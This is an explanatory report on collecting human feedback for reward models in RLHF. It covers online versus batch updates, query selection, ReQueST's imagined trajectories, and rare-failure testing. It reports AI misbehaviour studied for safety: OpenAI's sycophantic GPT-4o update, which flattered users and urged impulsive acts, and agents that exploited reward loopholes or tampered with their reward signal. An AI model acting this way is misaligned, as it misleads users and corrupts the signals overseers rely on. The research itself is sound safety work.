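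Continued feedback doesn't necessarily remove a pit, because the annotator may keep preferring the same kind of clip. New judgments help the reward model match the annotator's preferences, even where those preferences differ from the goal. The evidence for pits is thin, because each setting had only one human-labelled run. Demonstrations guided exploration better. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that had comparisons but no demonstrations made no progress.

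### How often to update

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the loop to language models and tried to run it almost continuously. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers, paused training whenever the answers fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit. Labeling was front-loaded, so three quarters of the labels collected after the first fit had arrived by halfway through training.

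On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels each, labelers preferred the online and offline models about equally often. On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, they preferred the online model's output for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Ziegler and colleagues warn that results varied considerably between training runs and that they could not afford to repeat runs with human labelers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The style tasks may have needed too few labels for online collection to matter.

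The drawbacks of online training were easier to see. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three, and the team often had to switch back to offline training to find it. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural, so the model wrote fluent text of the kind labelers rated lowest. Because labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler halt a run, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line.

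Collecting feedback during training hurt quality control most. The labelling company, Scale AI, checked its workers by mixing in questions with known answers. These questions used outputs from the original model, so they became recognisable as the policy changed. By the time Scale AI identified an unreliable worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers. In an earlier version, where workers rated outputs from 1 to 10, their standards also drifted as they got used to the changing outputs.

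This seems to have affected what the model learned. The summarisers trained purely on labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers still preferred their summaries to human-written reference summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labelers checked mainly for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The researchers did not notice this habit during the run and blame the online set-up for making it harder to spot.

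They concluded that batches were the right compromise. A team collects judgments on the current policy, trains a reward model, trains the policy against the frozen reward model, and then collects the next batch. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used this method in OpenAI's next attempt at summarisation, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). They sent labelers large batches, retrained on everything collected so far, and worked closely with the labelers, who agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons.

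In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained a new reward model and a new policy roughly every week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with each new policy and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers call this "iterated online" training, but acknowledge that the name is unusual because each round trains a new model instead of continuing with the old one. The process added 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness to 96,000 from earlier models. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's replies less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

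Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online model to one trained only on the earlier data, but the comparison was unfair because the online model had more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more models with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only data from the original model. The other used equal parts of data from the original model, from an intermediate method called best-of-n sampling (usually with 16 replies), and from the weekly models. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture.

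This is good evidence that judgments on better outputs are more useful than the same number of judgments on worse ones. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating, since two thirds of the mixture came from elsewhere. Bai and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers had probably also improved by the time they judged the later data. Frequent updates did not require excellent labels, since crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

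None of these experiments varied the interval alone. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that when they fine-tuned a reward model on written feedback, results were much the same for any reasonable interval. In another set of runs, they updated the reward model only when quality fell. Every 50 training steps, they collected about 100 expert judgments and compared their average with the previous checkpoint's. They used most of the expert judgments in those runs to detect over-optimization and choose between candidate reward models.

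Collecting human feedback on language models in batches, at intervals of days or weeks, therefore seems like the sensible default. An interval is too long if true quality begins to fall before the next batch arrives, so the longest workable interval depends on how hard the policy trains between batches.

### Which outputs to judge

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once, an *ensemble*, and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This method is meant to avoid using scarce human judgments on outputs that the reward model already scores correctly. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than picking clips at random and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they went back to random selection.

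In many random pairs of clips from Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent scores no points in either clip, so the annotator calls them equal and the reward model learns little from them.

Ye and Benton got a similar result with language models. They compared three ways of choosing outputs for expert feedback:

- at random;
- by how much the reward model's grades varied when it graded the same output ten times, relative to their mean;
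- by how far the reward model and the expert disagreed about an output's merit relative to others for the same prompt.

Ranking by disagreement requires an expert grade for every candidate, so it can't reduce the amount of grading and can only pick the most instructive examples. Neither selection method beat random choice, at the start of training or later. Two grading prompts written from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average.

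The test used a pool of about 100 outputs, with only 5 to 10 examples in each prompt and a stronger language model acting as the expert. It provides little evidence about choosing a few thousand comparisons from millions.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite case. Its best method, double Thompson sampling, keeps a range of reward models that are plausible given the judgments so far. To choose a pair, it draws one of these models at random and takes the response that model ranks highest, then draws again for the second response. The method needed far fewer queries than passive collection to reach the same performance. A simulator supplied the preferences, so human inconsistency didn't affect the results.

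These results can be reconciled. A reward model can be very unsure about a plainly mediocre output, and learning that output's exact score doesn't help the agent. Double Thompson sampling instead selects responses for feedback that might be the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues report that both the choice of scheme and the quality of the uncertainty estimates were critical, so it isn't surprising that simpler measures of uncertainty didn't help in Atari games or in Ye and Benton's test.

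Theory doesn't settle whether deliberate exploration is needed. Kang proves that a loop without it can still identify the best response quickly. Each round samples from the current policy, refits the reward model and updates the policy. The total loss from choosing the response the reward model ranks highest stays below a fixed limit, however long the loop runs. This works partly because the KL penalty keeps the policy from ruling out any response the starting policy could produce, so the loop keeps collecting evidence on the alternatives. The proof needs the same strong assumptions as Kang's result for fixed data.

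*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing samples deliberately can help greatly when coverage is poor. Half the samples in its scheme come from the current policy. The other half come from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen before training so that judgments on them leave as little uncertainty as possible about any other response. Two rounds are then enough, however badly the starting policy covers the good responses. But the scheme assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it requires solving a separate optimization problem for every prompt.

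The cruder choice of whether people pick the better or the worse reply can matter more than any of this. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful requests, they asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful reply, so conversations kept getting worse. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its data rarely included a good answer to a harmful request after the first turn. Some of the resulting policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved this, and Bai and colleagues advise having people choose the better reply instead.

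### Why fresh judgments help

Bai and colleagues expected their reward models to be least reliable at high scores, where they had the fewest examples, and online collection supplies examples in that range. Their final reward model, trained on all the data, picked the reply that crowdworkers preferred in 74% of pairs from the original model, 70% from the intermediate method, and 67% from the weekly models. Better replies are harder to tell apart, so as the agent improves, the reward model must become more discerning to stay as accurate.

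Kim and colleagues offer a theory of how the data improve. In an online loop, coverage (how well the data represent the responses that the ideal policy would favour) changes with each round, though most analyses treat it as fixed. The first batch comes from the starting policy and contains few of these responses, but if it is large enough, it still moves the policy towards them. The next batch then contains more of them, so the same number of comparisons gives a more precise estimate, which improves the batch after that.

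They quantify this for a simplified policy governed by a weighted sum of known features. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy may cover the ideal one, with 1 meaning perfect coverage. Let R bound the distance between the two policies' weights, and let ε be the error that remains at the end. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, and with the KL penalty weakened as R grows, the number of comparisons needed is about

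offline: C / ε²

online: max(R² / ε², C × log(R / ε))

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs about 1,000,000 comparisons and the online learner about 39,000. Poor coverage increases both totals, but the offline learner needs extra comparisons for every gain in precision, while the online learner needs them only until coverage has improved.

The first batch still has to be roughly as large as C, or the improvement may never start. The theory also suggests collecting the most judgments at the beginning, when coverage is worst, and at the end, when precision matters. Ibarz et al. and Ziegler et al. both collected more judgments early, but neither increased the rate again at the end.

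The experiments in the same paper fit the theory but don't test it in isolation. Kim and colleagues trained language models with DPO, using a reward model to choose between responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy trained on newly labelled responses in each of five rounds kept improving, while one trained five times on the first round's data stopped improving early and then got slightly worse. The results on a general chat benchmark that adjusts for length were as follows:

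| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% |
| Three passes over fixed data | 41.3% |
| One round of fresh data | 39.8% |
| Two rounds of fresh data | 43.2% |
| Three rounds of fresh data | 45.4% |

In the summarisation test, the online policies saw new comparisons in every round, so they used five times as many labels as the offline policy. Labels from a reward model cost almost nothing, but human labels cost much more. Bai and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, so their test is better evidence on whether fresh human judgments are worth the price.

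Coverage may not be the whole explanation either. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones at the same KL divergence. An offline algorithm still fell short when trained on data that an online run had generated, and neither better data quality nor larger policies removed the gap. Policies trained offline were better at telling good responses from bad ones, while those trained online were better at writing good responses. In this work, too, a model judged the new responses. Part of the apparent benefit of online feedback may therefore come from training on the policy's own output, which Song and colleagues found to help even without new judgments.

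### What repeated updating does not fix

Over-optimisation can persist after the reward model is retrained. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected simulated preferences, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy. Over-optimisation decreased with each iteration as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains also shrank. The results depended heavily on the starting policy. Restarting from the original policy each time was reliable but limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies started from earlier ones often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

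Ye and Benton ran into the same difficulty. When they corrected the reward model only by rewriting its grading instructions, almost all the improvement came in the first cycle. After 350 steps of training, they collected fresh feedback and revised the instructions, but the reward model generally agreed with the expert less on the policy's new outputs than it had on the original ones. They found over-optimization hard to undo, so they put a lot of effort into catching it early.

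Repeated updates can also cause a kind of over-optimization that has nothing to do with errors in the reward model. If the KL penalty measures divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, its reference point moves every round, and the pull of the reward compounds. Kim and colleagues show that after K rounds, the odds between two responses have changed by a factor of

exp(K × difference in reward / strength of the penalty)

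If the rewards of two responses differ by 1 and the divergence penalty has strength 1, the probability of the better response relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7 after one round and by 148 after five. Eventually the policy gives a single answer to each prompt, even if the reward model is perfect. In one chat experiment, a method of this type peaked at a win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the drift was still improving in round five, when it reached 44.1%. These differences are small, but the correction is easy to make because a developer only has to keep measuring divergence from the original policy.

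Collecting new judgments also doesn't make the reward model's predictions trustworthy. In the final stage of the weekly programme, crowdworkers liked the policies less than the reward models predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the shortfall to the shift in the policy's outputs during training, which is the problem online collection is meant to reduce. Weekly updates narrow the gap, but it can grow again between updates.

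### Reweighting old judgments

A cheaper idea is to keep the old judgments and change how much each one counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model during policy training on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This is *importance weighting*, a standard statistical correction for data drawn from the wrong distribution. ("Off-policy" has its ordinary meaning in the title: an earlier policy wrote the responses.)

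Suppose people compared two responses when the policy gave each a probability of 1%. The current policy gives the first a probability of 4% and the second 2%. It would produce this pair 4 × 2 = 8 times as often, so the comparison gets eight times as much weight. Comparisons between responses that the policy has almost stopped producing get almost no weight. A reward model of limited size can then use its capacity to distinguish between responses that the policy is now likely to produce.

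Ackermann and colleagues report that this produced more accurate reward models and better final policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chat, without new labels or samples. That makes it an attractive addition between batches.

Reweighting old judgments can't replace collecting new ones, because it adds no information. If the policy has moved to responses that nobody judged, there is nothing to reweight. When those responses were judged but very rare in the data, a few comparisons receive very large weights, and one careless judgment can dominate the result. Reweighting should work best while the policy is still fairly close to its starting point, which is also when a fixed reward model does the least harm.

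### Live user ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

A deployed product can collect feedback that is much more recent and much cheaper than a labelling company's. ChatGPT users, for example, can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained with a reward that included these ratings, then withdrew it because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI said that using the ratings may have contributed to the problem.

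On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but caused the damage in combination. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. It published no experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes, so the ratings' exact contribution is unknown.

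A combined reward can fail in this way even if nobody changes the older part. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total, the honest reply still scores higher by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 points. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.5 points. Small changes in weighting can reverse what the agent learns, and a developer who examines each signal separately won't see the reversal.

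OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in trials with a small share of users. Neither result is surprising in hindsight, because the evaluations did not measure sycophancy and the trials relied on the reactions of the people being flattered. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user trials looked good. It later called this the wrong decision, and has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

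## Asking people about outcomes that have not happened

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update only after users had received its flattering replies. Online feedback always comes after the behaviour it evaluates, so Leike and colleagues argue that it can't prevent unacceptable outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone. It also can't prevent reward hacking, since the agent has to find a loophole before anyone can close it. Preventing either requires a reward model that is accurate about outcomes the agent has never produced.

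The argument applies most to agents whose actions can do damage directly, such as a robot or an assistant that controls live accounts, because a reactive judgment comes too late. When a language model drafts an email during training, a person can mark down a disastrous draft before anyone sends it. Even for agents that act directly, training the reward model on near misses might be enough to prevent an actual disaster.

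### Judging imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this argument into a method called ReQueST. In ReQueST, people judge *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) that never took place.

1. The agent explores without any reward. An environment model trains on the records and learns which situations the agent may start in and what tends to follow each action.
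2. Software uses the environment model to construct imaginary trajectories, choosing ones whose labels should improve the reward model most.
3. A person labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The reward model retrains on all labels so far. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with it.
5. The agent enters the real environment and plans its actions using both models.

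The reward model consists of four neural networks that each estimate the probability that the user would label a step good, neutral or unsafe. The software averages their estimates, multiplies each average by a fixed reward chosen by the designers, and adds the results. In one test the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so even a small risk makes it unattractive. In another test the researchers used 10 for good and −1 for unsafe, to keep the agent from becoming too cautious.

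Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three settings. In the simplest, a person labels images of handwritten digits that the software generates. The training environment contains only the digits 5 to 9, and the test contains only 0 to 4. In the second, a navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right corner, near the trap, during the test. The third is Car Racing, a video game seen from above, where training and test conditions are the same.

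### Four kinds of query

The ideal query is the one whose answer would most improve the agent's later performance. Finding it would require predicting how the agent would behave after every possible answer, in an environment the designer may not know yet. ReQueST instead uses four simpler targets. In every round, it constructs one trajectory for each target.

| Query | What the software looks for | Error it can expose | Result in Car Racing |
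|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | Steps on which the four networks disagree most | Confusion about where a boundary lies | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Behaviour with the highest score | Overrated behaviour that an agent would exploit | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Behaviour with the lowest score | A wrong or incomplete idea of danger | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
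| Most novel | Trajectories unlike those already labelled | Mistakes where the networks agree but have no data | The car stands still |

The navigation task shows how a highest-reward query catches reward hacking. The reward model started with a few demonstrations, whose steps were neutral near the lower left corner and good at the goal, further up and to the right. It extrapolated that steps past the goal in the same direction were also good, so the first highest-reward queries landed in the upper right corner of the map. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent could act on it. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments also overrated some behaviour, but those mistakes were discovered only after the agent had exploited them.

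Reddy and colleagues also removed each kind of query in turn. In Car Racing, removing the lowest-reward queries did the most harm, because dangerous driving rarely appears in the data unless the software searches for it. In navigation, only the most uncertain queries were essential. With digits, novel queries helped at first but later wasted labels on images much like earlier ones.

Uncertain queries helped here, but in the Atari experiments, choosing clips by disagreement did no better than choosing at random. Reddy and colleagues suggest that these queries help in simple settings where the networks' disagreement accurately measures uncertainty. Software that constructs its queries can also search every situation the environment model can represent, whereas the Atari software could only choose among clips of what the agent had done.

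### Informative or realistic

A search for the most informative trajectory can end in a scene that makes no sense. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how well the trajectory meets one of the four targets, for instance its total predicted reward. p is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and λ sets how much weight realism gets.

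Suppose one trajectory has J = 5 and log p = −20, and a more ordinary one has J = 3 and log p = −4. If λ is 0, the first scores higher, 5 to 3. If λ is 0.2, the first scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the second scores 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so the software selects the ordinary one to ask people about. The choice flips at λ = 0.125.

The best value of λ differed between the tests. An intermediate value worked best for digits, while λ = 0 was essential in navigation. In Car Racing, the best results came from what Reddy and colleagues label λ = ∞, where every state in the trajectory must be the one the environment model predicts from the previous state and action.

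A navigation query with λ = 0 can jump from the starting corner to any point on the map, including the trap, although a real agent can only move there slowly. The researchers designed the navigation task so that λ = 0 should do best and the opposite extreme should fail, and they tested only those two settings. In Car Racing, the test resembles training, so there is less to gain from strange scenes, which people may also find hard to interpret. A low λ therefore suits tasks whose conditions will change after training, provided people can still understand the queries.

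Even a low λ can't produce situations that the environment model can't represent. In the digit test, the training environment lacked the digits 0 to 4, but the researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits. They acknowledge that this let ReQueST query users about the missing ones. A developer who has no records of a situation can't count on a generator to produce it.

### The navigation result

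In the navigation task, ReQueST's reward model classified all unsafe states as unsafe, and its agent never entered one during training or testing. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two methods that collected labels only on real behaviour. One generated that behaviour by following the current reward model, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, and the other by moving at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75% and never completed the task.

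The baselines had little chance of doing better, because an agent that starts in the lower left corner rarely reaches a trap in the upper right. When the researchers tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, which used labels on real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Imagined trajectories were useful because the test conditions differed from the training conditions.

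A program that knew the true rewards simulated the user in all three tests, so the experiments don't show whether people can judge such trajectories reliably. In the navigation test, the researchers also wrote the environment model's rules of motion by hand instead of having the model learn them. The 100% figure is therefore evidence that labels on unvisited states are valuable, but it doesn't show that a developer can learn an environment model good enough to obtain them.

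In Car Racing, the environment model learned from experience collected by driving at random. An agent that explores this way may visit states it is supposed to avoid. Reddy and colleagues reply that the same environment model can serve many later tasks, so exploration does less damage per task. This is a reasonable answer when the damage is minor, but it doesn't help with outcomes that are unacceptable even once. Their other suggestion, to train the environment model on safe demonstrations and records of past failures, is more promising.

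### Planning with the learned reward

A label on an imagined state is of little use to an agent that learns only from rewards for its own actions. The reward model may score a trap correctly, but the agent won't learn to avoid it until it enters the trap and receives the low score.

An agent that plans doesn't have this problem. Before acting, it uses the environment model to simulate many sequences of actions and the reward model to score each predicted state. It then carries out the beginning of the best sequence and plans again from the state it reaches. This is called *model predictive control*.

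Suppose that a short route to the goal spends three steps in a trap and leaves time for 20 steps at the goal, worth 1 each, while a detour leaves time for only 15. If the reward model has not been trained on the trap and scores it 0, the short route scores higher, 20 to 15. Once someone has labelled the trap unsafe, at −10 per step, the short route scores 20 − 30 = −10 and the agent takes the detour, even though it has never been in the trap. However, the label only adds a penalty, which a large enough gain at the goal would still outweigh.

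Leike and colleagues see two further advantages in planning. A correction to the reward model takes effect the next time the agent plans, without further practice in the environment. Planning should also remove the incentive to tamper with rewards. If an agent that learns from the rewards it receives ever overwrote the memory that stores its reward and then did nothing, it would tend to repeat this. A planning agent would evaluate the predicted outcome with its *current* reward model, which gives a low score to a future in which the task remains undone. The argument depends on the reward model scoring such futures correctly, which requires off-policy feedback.

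### Human judges in a 3D environment

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users and the random exploration with human contractors. Their agent sees a small arena in the first person and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

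Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each moving around the arena. They were told to explore as widely as possible without falling, and not to just eat apples. The environment model was trained on the 15,000 recorded trajectories.

In another session, a contractor provided the rewards by watching short imagined clips and drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment, rather than choosing among three labels. The curve was supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and drop to its minimum near the edge. The first 500 of these *reward sketches* covered clips with random actions and took eight hours. The software then searched for clips with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, and a contractor sketched 200 of those in two hours. The judgments took 10 person-hours in total, about as long as the comparisons for one Atari game, compared with 160 for the environment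 model.

| Agent | Apples eaten, out of three | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 on average | 3 to 20 times fewer than standard reinforcement learning during training |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900 in training, even in the best case |
| Random movement | 1 on average | In about half of the test episodes |

All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues made little effort to prevent them and think that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. They also repeated the procedure with every unsafe trajectory removed from the environment model's data, and the agent was about as safe as before. This is the best evidence so far that an environment model can learn about danger without accidents. Near misses were enough in this case, because contractors could recognise when the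 agent was too close to the edge.

Some dangers have no near misses. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor. The cup is safe until the grip opens, and then it breaks. They suggest training the environment model on dropped plastic cups and hoping that it generalises.

The richer form of feedback also mattered. An agent trained with the original three labels ate barely one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success. A sketch is informative even when the agent only moves towards an apple.

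But sketches that reward closeness give the agent a reason to stand next to an apple and never eat it. The researchers added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes learned to walk up to an apple, turn sharply away so that the apple left its view, and then turn back and repeat this. The loophole was in the handwritten bonus, not in the human judgments, but it shows that researchers still need to check what the agent does with the reward when people judge imagined outcomes.

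In a second version of the task, the distance between two red blocks encodes the reward that a standard agent receives. Pushing the blocks apart raises this reward for the rest of the episode. The standard agent did this and barely ate any apples, while ReQueST was the only method that could perform the task. The comparison somewhat favours ReQueST, because it takes its reward from the sketches and the contractors had instructions to draw the lowest reward near a block. Still, the result suggests that people can teach an agent not to tamper with its reward if they recognise the tampering. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find forms of tampering that people can't recognise.

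Two practical problems would make the method hard to use on a real robot. Planning a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. The researchers also had no good way to tell in advance which reward model would work. Accuracy on sketches held back from training correlated poorly with the agent's performance, so they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual environment. They point out that this isn't an option where failures have serious consequences.

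### Letting people find the dangers themselves

ReQueST keeps the user waiting while it searches for each new set of trajectories. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, consider this loop too slow for complex tasks. In their method, DROPJ, a person plays inside the environment model for a few minutes, as they would in the real game, and deliberately runs into danger. The person then sees random pairs of clips from these sessions and says which is better and why. The reward model trains once, and the agent plans with it as in ReQueST. In this report's terms, the feedback is both offline and off-policy.

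The reasons affect how strongly a preference counts. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 1 means that the person is certain to prefer the first clip. DROPJ reserves the strongest labels for cases where the other clip is unsafe, and might use 0.75 when both are safe and the person prefers one. A label of 0.75 fits best when the clips' summed rewards differ by log 3 ≈ 1.1, whereas training on a label of 1 keeps increasing the difference. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that the resulting reward model puts safety first, but their proof only shows that safety labels change the reward model more while it still gives both clips similar rewards. This makes safe behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

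DROPJ was tested with real users on Car Racing and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. Letting a person generate the trajectories required much less computation than other strategies and sometimes improved driving. Users' safety reasons could make the agent safer in the respects they named, but could also worsen its performance or other aspects of its safety.

However, DROPJ gives up the highest-reward queries that ReQueST uses to catch reward hacking before deployment. People play the game before a reward model exists, so they visit the dangers that come to mind, and the software has no model to search for mistakes. A developer could get some of the benefit of both methods by starting with a session of play, then adding a round or two of highest-reward queries once a reward model exists.

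### When the environment model is wrong

A planning agent searches for plans with high predicted reward, so it can exploit errors in the environment model as well as in the reward model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose environment model wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall. A person comparing two imagined routes may choose the one through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and that judgment then reinforces the error. The term λ log p in ReQueST does not prevent this, because p comes from the same environment model and may be high for an impossible event.

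Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead propose asking people which of two imagined clips is more *realistic*. They train the environment model on the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's log-probability in place of its summed reward. People can tell that a clip of someone walking through a maze's walls is unrealistic, even if they don't know how to solve the maze.

Starting from nothing, the method needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy that an environment model gets from 1,000 recorded steps. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. With 1,600 comparisons, concentrated on situations where the model was uncertain, accuracy in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number without this targeting raised it to 93.2%. A program with access to the true rules of the maze gave all the answers, so the experiments don't test how well people spot unrealistic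 clips. The safest course for anyone collecting off-policy feedback is to ask about realism separately and discard judgments on clips that couldn't happen.

### Describing outcomes in words

Both ReQueST experiments produced incomprehensible scenes, which the agenda had warned could happen when a generator has to depict states missing from its records. In Car Racing, the first queries were impossible to understand even when λ was high, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real scene and restrict how it could continue. In the 3D arena, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw a reward of zero when they couldn't tell what was happening, so any danger they couldn't make out was recorded as neutral.

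The agenda's alternative is to describe the outcome in words, as stories do when people learn about disasters from them. A sentence such as "the robot drops the cup on a child" makes clear what happened. But a robot receives camera images, so its reward model has to connect the sentence to images that nobody has recorded.

This difficulty largely disappears for a language-model agent, which reads messages and operates software by writing commands. Its environment is mostly text, so an invented log can look just like a real one. Researchers now produce many such logs to test agents. For *PropensityBench* (2025), a language model wrote scenarios that each specify a starting state, a target state and an illegal state. After automatic checks, a model judged whether the details were realistic and whether the set-up gave away clues. This check has a similar purpose to λ log p, but it rejects unrealistic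 scenarios outright instead of weighing realism against informativeness.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) relies on human experts to anticipate what could go wrong. The experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each family of failures, and a language model used these to generate 100 candidates for each of 16 types of risk. Filtering left 67 of each type, or 1,072 in total. This division of labour is sensible, but the experts' failure families limit how varied the generated scenarios can be.

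*AURA-Eval* (2026) cuts off an interaction log just before a decision and has an agent produce the next action, which is then classed as safe or unsafe. The scenarios come in pairs that share the same earlier agent behaviour but differ in circumstances. In one version, every action that would fulfil the user's request is unsafe, so the agent should refuse, raise the alarm or intervene. In the other, at least one action is both safe and useful. For example, a user might ask an agent to free up disk space when the only large folder is the sole backup of a company's records. The paired scenario adds a folder of temporary files that the agent can safely delete.

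All three use their scenarios to evaluate agents, not to train reward models. To turn the scenarios into off-policy feedback, a developer would have people judge several possible next actions for each log and train the reward model on those judgements. Pairs like those in *AURA-Eval* would be especially useful. In the first version of the disk example, deleting the large folder is wrong and refusing is right. In the second, deleting it is unnecessary and refusing is unhelpful, so a reward model that has learned only to favour refusals would get this version wrong.

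## Finding rare failures and blocking them

Invented scenarios cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated. An agent can also fail in unforeseen ways, in situations that will eventually arise in real use but that a test of ordinary size will probably miss. If the test misses a failure, the reward model doesn't cover it either, because people have never labelled an example of it.

### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

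Suppose an agent fails in one episode out of 10,000, where an episode is one complete attempt at its task. A team that tests the agent on 10,000 random episodes will find one failure on average, but the chance of finding none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team needs enough clean episodes that an agent with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them. If p is the failure rate and n the number of episodes, the condition is

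(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ log(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

With p = 1/10,000, that means about 30,000 episodes without a single failure. A test that tolerates one failure needs about 47,000.

If a person takes a minute to judge an episode, judging 30,000 episodes takes 500 hours. A test that finds no failures bounds the failure rate but gives the reward model no examples of failure to learn from. Collecting 100 examples by random sampling would take about a million judgments, or nearly 17,000 hours. The bound also applies only to the agent and conditions tested, so further training of the policy strictly requires a new test.

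Many uses require a failure rate much lower than one in 10,000. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of crash-free driving. By the formula above, the company would have to test its car for about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying.

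### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for failures deliberately. In its general form it has four steps:

1. A person or a program looks for inputs that are likely to make the system fail.
2. People label what the system does with them.
3. The system trains on these labels together with the old ones.
4. The search starts again on the retrained system, which may have different weaknesses.

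A reward model fails when it gives a bad outcome a high score. Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to find such outcomes, which the user would review and add to the feedback. They warned that this might solve the problem but require more labels than anyone could feasibly provide.

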